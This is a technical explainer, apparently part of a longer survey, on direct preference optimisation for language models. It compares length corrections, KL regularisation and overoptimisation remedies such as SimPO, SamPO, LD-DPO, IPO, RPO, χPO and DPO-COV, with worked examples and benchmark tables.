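The penalty stopped the growth in length after the first round, when answers had already become 50% longer. Without it, they were almost three times as long by round 3, and the raw win rate was seven points higher. The length-controlled win rate was five points lower, so the extra length probably impressed the judge more than it improved the answers. (The paper's text gives this length-controlled rate as 12%, which appears to be the gap between the two rates.)

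Results on other benchmarks were less clear. On Arena-Hard, the round 3 model scored 20.7% with the penalty and 18.1% without it, but a single round of ordinary DPO scored 22.1%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 73.7% after round 1 to 66.4% after round 2. The penalty, first applied in round 2, may have led the model to write out less of its working. But round 2 was also the first to use the model's own answers, and there are no GSM8K scores for the unpenalised rounds, so the cause is uncertain.

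### One pair under each method

The remaining methods change how DPO sums over tokens instead of adding a per-token penalty. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its implicit reward is β times the sum of the tokens' log-ratios. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this summation makes DPO overestimate the reward margin when the chosen answer is longer and underestimate it when the chosen answer is shorter.

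In a worked example, one answer in a pair has 200 tokens and the other has 100, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. The change per token is the same, so any difference in reward comes from length. The table uses β = 0.1 except for averaging, which needs a larger value.

| Method | Reward, 200 tokens | Reward, 100 tokens | Weight if the longer is chosen | Weight if the shorter is chosen |
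|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Length penalty, α = 0.01 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Average per token, β = 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal numbers of tokens (SamPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half weight for extra tokens (LD-DPO) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The rewards in the penalty row include the length term. The penalty gives more weight to pairs where the shorter answer was chosen, whereas averaging and sampling treat pairs the same whichever answer is longer. If annotators favour length, averaging and sampling will still learn that preference from the labels.

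A pair's effect on the model depends on more than its weight, because the gradient also sums over tokens. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, plain DPO raises the log-probabilities of the 200 and lowers those of the 100, with every token counting equally. Averaging makes each token of the longer answer count half as much as one in the shorter answer, while sampling uses only half of the longer answer's tokens.

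### Averaging per token

Length-normalised DPO divides each answer's summed log-ratio by its number of tokens. The resulting average is typically so small that β has to be much larger than in plain DPO. With β = 0.1, both rewards in the example would be 0.005, and the margin would hardly move during training. Lu and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the usual β and multiplies both averages by the pair's mean length, which is 150 tokens in the example.

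SimPO, which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages as well but drops the reference model. Its margin is

m = β · log π(chosen | x) / |chosen| − β · log π(rejected | x) / |rejected| − γ,

where γ is a fixed amount by which the chosen answer should win. For example, suppose the longer answer has a log-probability of −180 and the shorter one −100. The averages are −0.9 and −1.0 per token, so the longer answer is ahead by 0.1. With β = 2 and γ = 1, its margin is −0.8 if it is the chosen answer, which gives a weight of 0.69. If the shorter one is chosen, the margin is −1.2 and the weight 0.77. Doing without the reference model saves memory but also removes the anchor that limits drift.

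Averaging takes length out of the comparison between two answers, but it does not make the trained model indifferent to length. In length-normalised DPO, the reward is β times the average log-ratio plus a constant c for each prompt. Solving for the model gives

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = |y| · (r(x, y) − c) / β.

The change in an answer's log-probability is now proportional to its length. If r − c is 0.1 and β is 5, an answer of 100 tokens becomes 7 times more probable, and an equally good one of 200 tokens becomes 55 times more probable. Poor answers, with rewards below c, lose probability at the same rate, so long ones lose the most. In the ideal solution of plain DPO, two equally good answers gain by the same factor regardless of length. The sum therefore causes problems during training and in how the model generalises to new answers, not in the theoretical optimum.

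This may explain why averaging does not reliably shorten answers. In *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) report AlpacaEval 2 results for SimPO and DPO in four settings, with answer lengths in characters. They took the DPO figures from the SimPO paper.

| Starting model | DPO, length-controlled | DPO, length | SimPO, length-controlled | SimPO, length |
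|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 15.1% | 1,477 | 17.7% | 1,803 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 26.8% | 1,808 | 29.7% | 2,350 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 18.2% | 1,585 | 21.6% | 1,818 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 40.3% | 1,883 | 43.9% | 1,788 |

SimPO's length-controlled win rate is about three points higher in all four settings, but its answers are longer in three of them. LMPO, by Li, Xia and colleagues, adds a margin that depends on the two answers' average probabilities. Both Mistral models wrote answers at least 20% shorter when trained with LMPO than with SimPO, with an equal or higher length-controlled win rate. On Arena-Hard, however, the Llama-3 base model wrote longer answers with LMPO than with any other method, at 1,114 tokens against 877 with SimPO and 563 with DPO.

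### Sampling equal numbers of tokens

Lu and colleagues object that averaging smooths out differences between tokens. Their method, SamPO, keeps every token of the shorter answer, draws the same number at random from the longer one, and sums the log-ratios of these tokens as in plain DPO. This sampling adds random noise to the margin. If individual log-ratios in the example have a standard deviation of 0.5, drawing 100 of the 200 tokens gives the margin a standard deviation of about 0.35.

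One experiment tested whether length alone can distort training. It trained Tulu 2, a model with 13 billion parameters, separately on two sets of 27,000 pairs selected from UltraFeedback. The chosen answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. Each model's score was averaged over five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The starting model averaged 49.7.

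| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Training with DPO on pairs whose chosen answer was the shorter one seriously damaged the model. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 37.2 to 6.0. SamPO avoided the collapse but only kept the average score at its starting level, so these benchmarks show little learning from those pairs. Selecting pairs by length may also have changed the mix of prompts and the quality gaps between answers, so the contrast may not be due to length alone.

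Training on all of UltraFeedback gave the following results on AlpacaEval 2, where LC is the length-controlled win rate and lengths are in tokens:

| Method | Tulu 2 13B, LC | Length | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LC | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0% | 262 | 22.9% | 421 |
| DPO | 15.0% | 372 | 23.2% | 422 |
| Length penalty | 13.4% | 250 | 27.4% | 377 |
| SimPO | 7.8% | 336 | 31.3% | 375 |
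| Averaged DPO | 14.5% | 283 | – | – |
| SamPO | 17.6% | 339 | 32.0% | 375 |

SamPO has the highest win rate on both models, although it shortens answers by only about a tenth. On Tulu 2, the penalty removes all of the added length but loses some of DPO's gain in quality.

SamPO doesn't always reduce length. With Pythia-2.8B on the HH dialogues, it cut the average from 250 tokens under DPO to 113, and its win rate against the starting model rose from 74% to 83%. But on the TL;DR summaries, its answers were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54. The length penalty barely shortened answers on the HH dialogues, from 250 tokens to 246, which conflicts with Park and colleagues' results. The 246 figure may be a copying error, because another method in the table has the same length to two decimal places.

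Human annotators also judged answers from a 72-billion-parameter model trained with SamPO on 480,000 preference pairs. They rated 78% of its answers acceptable, compared with 72% for DPO and 70% for the starting model. The largest gain over DPO was ten points, in logical reasoning. Lu and colleagues don't give answer lengths for this test, so it supports a gain in quality but doesn't show whether SamPO's answers were shorter.

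### Discounting the extra tokens

LD-DPO, introduced in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), keeps all the tokens but reduces the weight of the extra ones in the longer answer. If the shorter answer has T tokens, LD-DPO counts the first T tokens of the longer answer in full and multiplies the log-probabilities of the rest by a factor δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 this is plain DPO, and at δ = 0 the extra tokens have no effect. The paper calls this factor α, but it is unrelated to the length penalty.

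The paper's theoretical argument compares the slope of the loss with respect to each answer's probability. The slope is steeper for the less probable answer, which is usually the longer one, so the paper concludes that DPO concentrates on long answers. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a very small probability can only change by a very small amount. With respect to log-probabilities, which are closer to what training adjusts, the two slopes are always equal in size. The paper argues more convincingly that making a long chosen answer more probable teaches the model to write at length, while making a long rejected answer less probable doesn't teach it to write a short one.

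They trained base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval 2 results for the instruction-tuned versions, with lengths in tokens, were:

| Method | Llama-2-13B, LC | Length | Llama-3-8B, LC | Length | Qwen2-7B, LC | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.5% | 452 | 38.3% | 326 | 34.1% | 373 |
| DPO | 25.5% | 487 | 40.2% | 393 | 35.6% | 437 |
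| Length penalty | 26.3% | 461 | 41.1% | 318 | 38.9% | 365 |
| SimPO | 26.4% | 471 | 39.1% | 374 | 35.1% | 430 |
| SamPO | 26.1% | 484 | 40.8% | 368 | 37.1% | 399 |
| LD-DPO | 28.2% | 449 | 44.0% | 308 | 40.9% | 356 |

In all six settings, LD-DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate and gave shorter answers than the starting model. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.1 to 2.9 points. LD-DPO had an advantage in tuning, since Liu, Bai and colleagues tried ten values of δ but ran the length penalty only at α = 0.05. They did not report raw AlpacaEval win rates. On Arena-Hard with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LD-DPO gave shorter answers than DPO and had about the same raw win rate (28.0% against 27.6%).

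The penalty outperformed SamPO on all three instruction-tuned models but did worse on all three base models, so neither is better in general.

The best δ was 0.3 for Llama-2, 0.5 for Llama-3 and 0.6 for Qwen2, and about 0.1 to 0.2 lower for the base versions. On Llama-3, lowering δ from 1 to 0.5 removed most of the extra length, and going lower made the answers worse. Liu, Bai and colleagues think these results suggest that longer answers contain some useful information, and that stronger models are better at learning from it. The evidence for the second claim comes from only three model families.

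### Averaging in a mathematics model

*Limite 1B* by Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) describes a model with one billion parameters that specialises in mathematics. Its developers first trained it to imitate a larger model's solutions, then ran one pass of length-normalised DPO with β = 5, for 140 updates of 128 preference pairs each. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answers in these pairs, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. The developers then used reinforcement learning and further training on worked solutions.

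These solutions can run to tens of thousands of tokens, which makes the plain sum hard to use. In an answer of 50,000 tokens, an average log-ratio of only 0.001 adds up to an implicit reward of 5 at β = 0.1. If the rejected answer were much shorter, the pair's weight would drop to about 0.007 after almost no change in the model. With averaging and β = 5, the same shift gives a reward of 0.005 and leaves the weight near 0.5. The weight then hardly slows training, so the developer has to limit the number of steps.

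Prignano and colleagues chose averaging so that the training signal would favour neither longer nor shorter answers, but solutions still became 19% to 59% longer on all seven benchmarks after this stage. They didn't compare averaging with summed DPO, which might have lengthened the solutions more.

The extra length was useful when the token limit was high enough. With a limit of about 127,000 tokens per answer, accuracy rose by 4 to 9 points on all seven benchmarks. With a limit of about 61,000, it fell on four of them, presumably because more solutions hit the limit. The first round of reinforcement learning then made the solutions shorter than they had been before DPO, with similar accuracy on most benchmarks at the higher limit.

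### Choosing a method and noticing over-correction

A length penalty suits a dataset in which an audit has found a preference for longer answers after accounting for quality, because the penalty can subtract that preference from the reward. It is less suitable when some prompts need much longer answers than others, because it deducts the same amount for every token. Averaging suits long answers whose lengths vary widely. SamPO keeps the usual scale of β and has no extra setting to tune, but its random sampling adds noise.

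LD-DPO gives finer control but requires tuning δ. It also assumes that the end of the longer answer matters least. That is reasonable for a chat answer that ends in padding, but a mathematical solution usually ends with its result, so a small δ would largely exclude the most important tokens from training.

A win rate alone may not show that a length correction has gone too far. In Lu and colleagues' dialogue test, SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens and still beat the starting model's 79% of the time, although many left out necessary content. In one case, the preferred answer offered to send some links, while SimPO replied only "Sure!". On summaries, where missing content is easier to notice, SimPO won only 33% of comparisons, and some of its sentences were ungrammatical.

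Developers should read a sample of the shortest answers and compare their length with that of the reference model's answers. They can also use tasks that require written working, such as GSM8K, to check whether the model has started to skip steps. If training uses a length penalty, α is probably too high when the model orders trusted pairs correctly less often if the better answer is the longer one.

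## Keeping the model close to the reference

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective applies to answers the model generates, but DPO training never measures the divergence on those answers. The reference strength β therefore controls drift from the reference model much less directly than the derivation implies.

### What β controls

Let h be the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, so that m = βh. If the labels imply a finite margin, β determines how far the model has to move from the reference to reach it. An 80% preference implies a margin of 1.39, which requires h = 1.39 at β = 1 and h = 13.9 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the model therefore multiplies the odds of the better answer by about a million.

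Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider two answers, one of which always wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 100% preference requires an infinite reward gap. The best model multiplies the reference model's odds of the losing answer by e^(−gap/β), so an infinite gap makes those odds zero for any β.

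People rarely all prefer the same answer, but a small sample of their labels will often be unanimous. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it 51% of the time. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, which cannot show any disagreement.

In practice β still matters, because training stops long before the optimum and a larger β makes a pair's gradient weight shrink after a smaller shift from the reference. Unlike DPO, ordinary RLHF has a separate reward model that developers regularise. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this makes RLHF more robust, because it keeps the rewards from approaching infinity.

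### A fixed target for the margin

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with the probability that an answer beats a randomly drawn one. This lies between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. Solving the KL-limited objective as before shows that, for any two answers, the best model has

h = (win probability of the first − win probability of the second) / β.

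A label, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, can stand in for the difference in win probabilities. Counting each pair in both orders gives (h − 1/β)² + h², which has the same minimum as

( h − 1/(2β) )².

IPO's target margin is ½ for every pair, and training reduces larger margins. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one always wins, the best IPO model chooses the winner 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. In a test with three ranked answers, DPO converged to the top answer at every β, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model when β was large.

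IPO also limits the effect of flipped labels, since a flip rate of ε shrinks the average target to ½ · (1 − 2ε), or 0.3 at a 20% flip rate. But *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that training with a single target pushes hard pairs too far apart and holds back easy ones.

IPO still doesn't tie the probability of each answer to its probability under the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum if the data cover every answer the reference model could write, but their appendix gives an example with infinitely many optima when the data do not.

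### Overoptimisation during training

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation in ordinary RLHF. They used a fixed reward model in place of human annotators, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the fixed model's scores as they optimised against the second.

Rafailov and colleagues designed their 2024 study as the counterpart for methods without a reward model. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses the loss max(0, 1 − m). For each loss, they trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

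For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The early peak at a quarter of the data came after about 180 updates, soon after the learning rate finished its 150-step warm-up. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the peak's exact position is uncertain.

They fitted the win rates with the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for reinforcement learning,

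d · (a − b · log d), with d = √KL,

where a and b are constants. This halved the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the data support a rise and fall but not one particular formula.

The smallest model drifted furthest from the reference and started to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO generally ended with a lower KL divergence than the other losses at the same β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no overoptimisation. A larger β reduced the final divergence under every loss.

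The decline did not show up in the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy on preference pairs were barely related to the win rate. IPO's accuracy was weakly related to it, but only because larger models did better on both.

### Why chosen answers become less probable

Both log-ratios can fall while the margin grows, and *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) argues that this is likely. Earlier training has made both answers far more probable than meaningless text, so forgetting tends to lower both probabilities. Once the margin is large, the gradient weight is close to zero and nothing raises them again.

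Some decline in the average log-ratio of the chosen answers, log(π/π_ref), is normal even in a successful run. Developers usually train the reference model on the chosen answers first, so these answers resemble its own samples. For samples from the reference model, the average log-ratio is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start of training and negative once the model has changed. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rose early in this decline and fell later.

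### Imitating the chosen answers

One remedy adds a term that rewards the model for giving the chosen answers a high probability. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive it from a cautious treatment of uncertain rewards. Many reward functions fit the labels about equally well but disagree about answers outside the data. For each candidate model π, their method assumes a reward function r that fits the labels reasonably well but scores π's answers badly. It then picks the model that does best under this assumption:

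maximise over π the minimum over r of { η · [ average r of π's answers − average r of the chosen answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + L(r) }.

L(r) is the usual reward-model loss on the labels, and η sets the degree of caution. The derivation has four steps:

1. Swap the maximum and the minimum. This is valid if the set of possible reward functions is, roughly speaking, convex.
2. For a fixed r, the best π is the reweighted reference model from the derivation of DPO. Its average reward minus the KL penalty is β · log Z(x).
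3. This leaves η · [ β · log Z(x) − r(x, chosen) ] + L(r) to minimise over r.
4. Write r as β · log( π / π_ref ) + β · log Z(x). The log Z terms cancel, L(r) becomes the DPO loss, and the reference model's probability of the chosen answer is a constant that drops out.

The resulting loss for one pair, which Liu and colleagues call regularised preference optimisation (RPO), is

−log σ(m) − ηβ · log π(chosen | x).

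The imitation term raises the chosen answer's weight in the gradient to σ(−m) + η and leaves the rejected answer's at σ(−m). It therefore changes the direction of a pair's update, whereas changing β rescales it. Liu and colleagues used η = 0.005, which adds only 1% to the chosen answer's weight at the start of training but doubles it at a margin of 5.3, where DPO's own gradient has almost vanished. This value is meant for code that multiplies η by β. At β = 0.01, leaving out that factor makes the term 100 times stronger.

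Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only preference label ranks the first above the second. Any model that gives the second answer zero probability minimises the DPO loss, however it divides the probability between the other two.

| Model | Probabilities | Average reward | KL from the reference |
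|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.68 | 0 |
| One possible DPO optimum | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| RPO optimum | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The two trained models are almost equally far from the reference model, but one performs worse than the reference and the other performs as well as possible. The imitation term kept the model giving answers that annotators approved of, but did not keep it close to the reference model in general.

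Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, using the same settings for DPO and RPO. The direct comparison uses GPT-4's judgments on 150 prompts, and the AlpacaEval 2 columns give win rates against GPT-4.

| Starting model | RPO against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO | RPO | AlpacaEval 2, raw: DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 56.0% | 21.2% | 23.3% | 17.3% | 21.0% |
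| Gemma-7B | 54.0% | 15.4% | 15.5% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

RPO is ahead in every evaluation, but the standard error of the direct comparisons is about 4 points, and the AlpacaEval gains with Gemma are negligible. The chosen answers stayed notably more probable under RPO than under DPO. However, the imitation term directly raises their probability, so this is weak evidence that the model drifted less from the reference overall.

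Liu and colleagues also prove that the trained model's shortfall in reward relative to any model whose answers the data cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of preference pairs. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, object that the proof needs the convexity assumption from step 1, which language models don't satisfy. They construct a case in which the assumption doesn't hold and DPO with an imitation term fails.

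### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL divergence itself penalises the model too weakly for favouring answers that the reference model rarely writes. KL averages the logarithm of π/π_ref over the model's answers, while the chi-squared divergence, up to constants, averages the ratio. An answer that becomes 100 times more probable counts as 4.6 in the KL average and 100 in the chi-squared average. In the three-answer example, the average ratio is 3.1 for the DPO optimum and 2.2 for RPO, so the average ratio separates the two models more clearly than KL does.

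Their method, χPO, penalises the sum of both divergences. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty changes the implicit reward to

β · [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) + log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ].

The margin is still the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's, but it is now clipped at plus or minus twice the largest possible reward. The logarithm is still needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can give some answers a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for the reward then no longer holds.

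If rewards range from 0 to R, the best model under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about e^(R/β) times as probable as the reference model does. Under χPO, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

Huang and colleagues show the consequence with four answers. A common answer has a true reward of 0.5, and two rare answers have rewards of 1 and 0. The remaining answer also has a reward of 0. With few pairs, the data may contain neither rare answer, and the learned reward may then mix them up. If the reference probabilities are 50% for the common answer, 5% for each rare one and 40% for the rest, the formulas give:

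| Model | Common answer | Overrated rare answer | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 62% | 17% | 0.33 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

At β = 0.1, the same wrong reward badly degrades the DPO model, while the χPO model still improves on the reference. A larger β prevents this in the example here, but Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's advantage over DPO increases as the rare answers become rarer and the dataset becomes larger.

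The main theorem compares χPO with any other model π*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall in reward after training on n pairs is at most

√(C/n) + β · C + 1/(βn),

where C is the average of π*/π_ref over the answers π* writes. The middle term is the cost of caution, and the last is the cost of trusting an inaccurate reward. With the best β the bound becomes √(C/n), so χPO competes with every model that the data cover well. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered model it could learn. The best β depends on C, which a developer doesn't know. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n is a safe default, but the bound then grows with C rather than √C.

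This guarantee is of little use for long answers. C is always at least e^KL, so a model with a KL divergence of 15 from the reference has a C above three million. The omitted constants also grow exponentially with the range of the rewards.

The theorem also assumes that every model that training could produce has bounded implicit rewards on all answers, including those outside the data. The loss can't enforce this, because it still contains only two answers per prompt. If their log-ratios fall to −5 and −15, both probability ratios are close to zero, and χPO's margin at β = 0.1 is 1.0, the same as DPO's. The extra term therefore has almost no effect once both answers become much less probable.

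### Penalties on sampled answers

The direct remedy is to sample answers from the model during training and penalise the KL divergence on them. The average log-ratio over these answers estimates the divergence, but it doesn't work as an ordinary loss because its expected gradient is zero when the samples are treated as fixed. The correct gradient multiplies each answer's log-ratio by the gradient of its log-probability, as in reinforcement learning. This brings back some of the complexity that DPO removed, and Guo and colleagues estimate that generating text takes 10 to 100 times as many computing resources as training on it.

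A version that needs less compute samples answers from the reference model once, before training, and adds the imitation term on those answers. Liu and colleagues' derivation allows this choice. The term then equals, up to a constant, KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction, which penalises a model for no longer giving the reference model's answers but only lightly for adding new ones. If the model moves half its probability to an answer that the reference model writes once in a million times, KL(π_ref ‖ π) rises to only 0.7, while KL(π ‖ π_ref) rises to 6.2.

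### Separating the regulariser from the labels

Guo and colleagues split the DPO loss into a part that uses the label and a part that doesn't. For one pair, with L(m) = −log σ(m), the split is

L(m) = −m/2 + ½ · [ L(m) + L(−m) ].

The term −m/2 pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down with a constant weight. The bracketed term stays the same if the two answers are swapped and is smallest at m = 0, so it pulls the model back towards the reference. A developer can compute it for any two answers without a preference label.

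Ordinary DPO computes the bracket only on labelled pairs, which is why the probabilities of both answers in a pair can fall together. Guo and colleagues prove that if the bracket covered all possible answers, the optimum (where one exists) would change the probability of every unlabelled answer by the same factor. Training could then no longer raise one unlabelled answer relative to another.

Covering all answers is impossible, so their method, PRO, treats all the unlabelled ones as a single answer. Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled answers, so it can be computed without sampling. They report that PRO performs as well as DPO or better. But a typical labelled answer has a tiny probability, so the combined answer has a probability of nearly 1 under both models. PRO can therefore stop the probabilities of labelled answers from falling too far, but it doesn't respond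 when probability moves from one unlabelled answer to another.

A single regulariser also treats all prompts alike. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a reference model that is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. They prove that DPO, IPO and a broad class of similar losses can't improve the model on the prompts where the reference is poor without making it worse on the others. The class includes χPO's loss without the cut-off.

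Staying close to the reference does not always help. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, Sun (2026) lowers the probability of the reference model's most likely answer whenever the model in training still gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 41.8% with DPO to 46.4%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 66.9% to 78.2%. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Sun chose the settings by their scores on the same benchmark. Sun also doesn't report KL divergence. Still, the results suggest that it is more useful to limit drift towards untested answers than to limit all change from the reference.

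### β and wrong labels

A larger β limits the harm from wrong labels because it limits all learning. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and training reaches a margin of 1 in the right or the wrong direction. The trained model then writes the better answer with these probabilities:

| β | Margin of 1 for the better answer | Margin of 1 for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
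| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 undoes most of the damage in the last column, but also most of the progress in the middle one. It helps overall only if wrong margins are common or especially harmful. This fits the results of Gao, Alon and Metzler, who added label noise and found that raising β generally didn't help.

For the same shift in the model, a larger β even gives more relative weight to labels the model contradicts. A pair at h = −10 has 2.7 times the gradient weight of one at h = 10 when β is 0.1, and about 150 times when β is 0.5. Strong regularisation may also make the model learn cruder features, such as length. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the implicit reward in small models and in runs held close to the reference. It therefore makes sense to correct the labels before choosing β.

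Noise also affects the imitation term, which raises the probability of the worse answer in a flipped pair, with a weight of at least η throughout training.

### What to log and when to stop

Quality can peak early, so most checkpoints should fall in the first quarter of the data, for example at 5%, 10%, 15% and 25%. At each one, a developer should sample answers to the same few hundred held-out prompts and record the length-controlled win rate against the reference model, the KL divergence and the answer length. The average log-ratios of held-out chosen and rejected answers are also worth logging, as two separate numbers. The KL estimate needs samples drawn at temperature 1, because a lower temperature changes the distribution.

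| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| Win rate rises while the chosen answers' log-ratio falls | Continue, since some decline is normal |
| KL keeps rising but the win rate is flat over several checkpoints | Stop and keep the earliest of these checkpoints |
| Win rate is more than two standard errors below its peak in a paired comparison | Stop and return to the peak |
| Both log-ratios fall quickly, the margin widens and the win rate doesn't improve | Stop, then try an imitation term or a larger β |
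| Total KL rises but KL per token is steady | Check answer length before changing β |
| Training loss and accuracy improve but the win rate doesn't | Don't count this as a reason to continue |

The KL divergence at which win rate peaks depends on the model, the loss and the length of the answers, so no particular value works as a general limit. A developer can find a rough limit for one setup by running two or three values of β and noting the divergence at each run's peak.

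## Combining the corrections in one loss

Chen and colleagues' DPO-COV combines a noise term for each pair, a length penalty and an imitation term in one loss. COV stands for corruption, overoptimisation and verbosity. Because the noise term and the length penalty act on the same margin, changing one also changes the effect of the other.

### Building the loss

Plain DPO minimises −log σ(m). DPO-COV changes this loss in three steps:

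1. Add α · (|chosen| − |rejected|) to the margin, which is the length penalty.
2. Add a noise term ξ to the margin, and charge λ · |ξ| for it.
3. Subtract ηβ · log π(chosen | x), which rewards the model for imitating the chosen answer.

The loss for one pair is then

−log σ(m + ξ) + λ · |ξ| − ηβ · log π(chosen | x), with

m = β · log( π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) − β · log( π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) + α · ( |chosen| − |rejected| ).

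With λ = 1 and α = η = 0, the combined loss is plain DPO. Turning on one correction at a time gives R3M, length-penalised DPO or RPO.

Chen and colleagues derive the loss much as Liu and colleagues derived the imitation term, but they also fit noise terms and subtract α per token from every answer's reward. For a fixed reward r, the best model's advantage over the chosen answers, after the KL penalty, is

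β · log Z(x) − [ r(x, chosen) − α · |chosen| ].

When r is written in terms of the model, log Z(x) and α · |chosen| cancel, leaving only −β · log( π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ). The length penalty therefore affects the margin but not the imitation term. If the labels favour long answers, so does the imitation term, and α does not offset this.

The noise term can also counteract the length penalty. When ξ takes its best value, a pair's gradient weight is the smaller of σ(−m) and λ. The length penalty lowers m when the chosen answer is shorter than the rejected one, which increases the pair's weight. With α = 0.01 and a chosen answer 200 tokens shorter, the penalty raises the weight at the start of training from 0.5 to 0.88. A cap of λ = 0.7 removes about half of that increase, treating the pair as a suspected labelling error only because its chosen answer is shorter.

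### One pair at the published settings

Chen and colleagues used β = 0.05, λ = 0.7 and α = η = 0.0005. Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200. Training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 4, to −240, and lowered the rejected answer's by 2.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in implicit reward | 0.05 × (4 + 2) | 0.30 |
| Length term | 0.0005 × 100 | 0.05 |
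| Margin | 0.30 + 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Noise term | max(−0.85 − 0.35, 0) | 0 |
| Preference loss | −log σ(0.35) | 0.533 |
| Imitation loss | 0.0005 × 0.05 × 240 | 0.006 |

The preference loss raises the chosen answer's probability with a weight of σ(−0.35), or 0.413. The imitation term adds 0.0005, about a thousandth as much. The two weights would be equal only at a margin of 7.6, where the log-ratios of the two answers differ by about 150.

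The length term lowers the weight from 0.426 to 0.413, a change of 3%. It matters more if training continues long enough. In the theoretical optimum, 100 extra tokens lower an answer's probability by 63% at these settings. This length penalty is still weak compared with the one in Park and colleagues' main dialogue runs, where α/β was up to ten times larger.

The noise term is zero for this pair because it becomes positive only when the margin falls below −0.85. At β = 0.05, this means that the log-ratios differ by 17 in the wrong direction. Few pairs are likely to reach that margin in a short training run, so at these settings DPO-COV is close to plain DPO, at least early in training.

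### The online version

In the online version, the model collects new preference pairs as it trains. For each prompt, the reference model writes one answer and the current model writes the other, and a judge labels the pair. The noise term and the length penalty work as before, but the third term changes sign and applies to the reference model's answer, whether or not the judge preferred it:

−log σ(m + ξ) + λ · |ξ| + ηβ · log π(reference answer | x).

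Minimising this loss makes the reference model's answers less probable. The offline version uses pessimistic estimates for answers outside the data because no new labels will be collected to check them. Online, the judge can correct a mistaken estimate in the next round, so the method uses optimistic estimates for unfamiliar answers, which makes the model more likely to try them.
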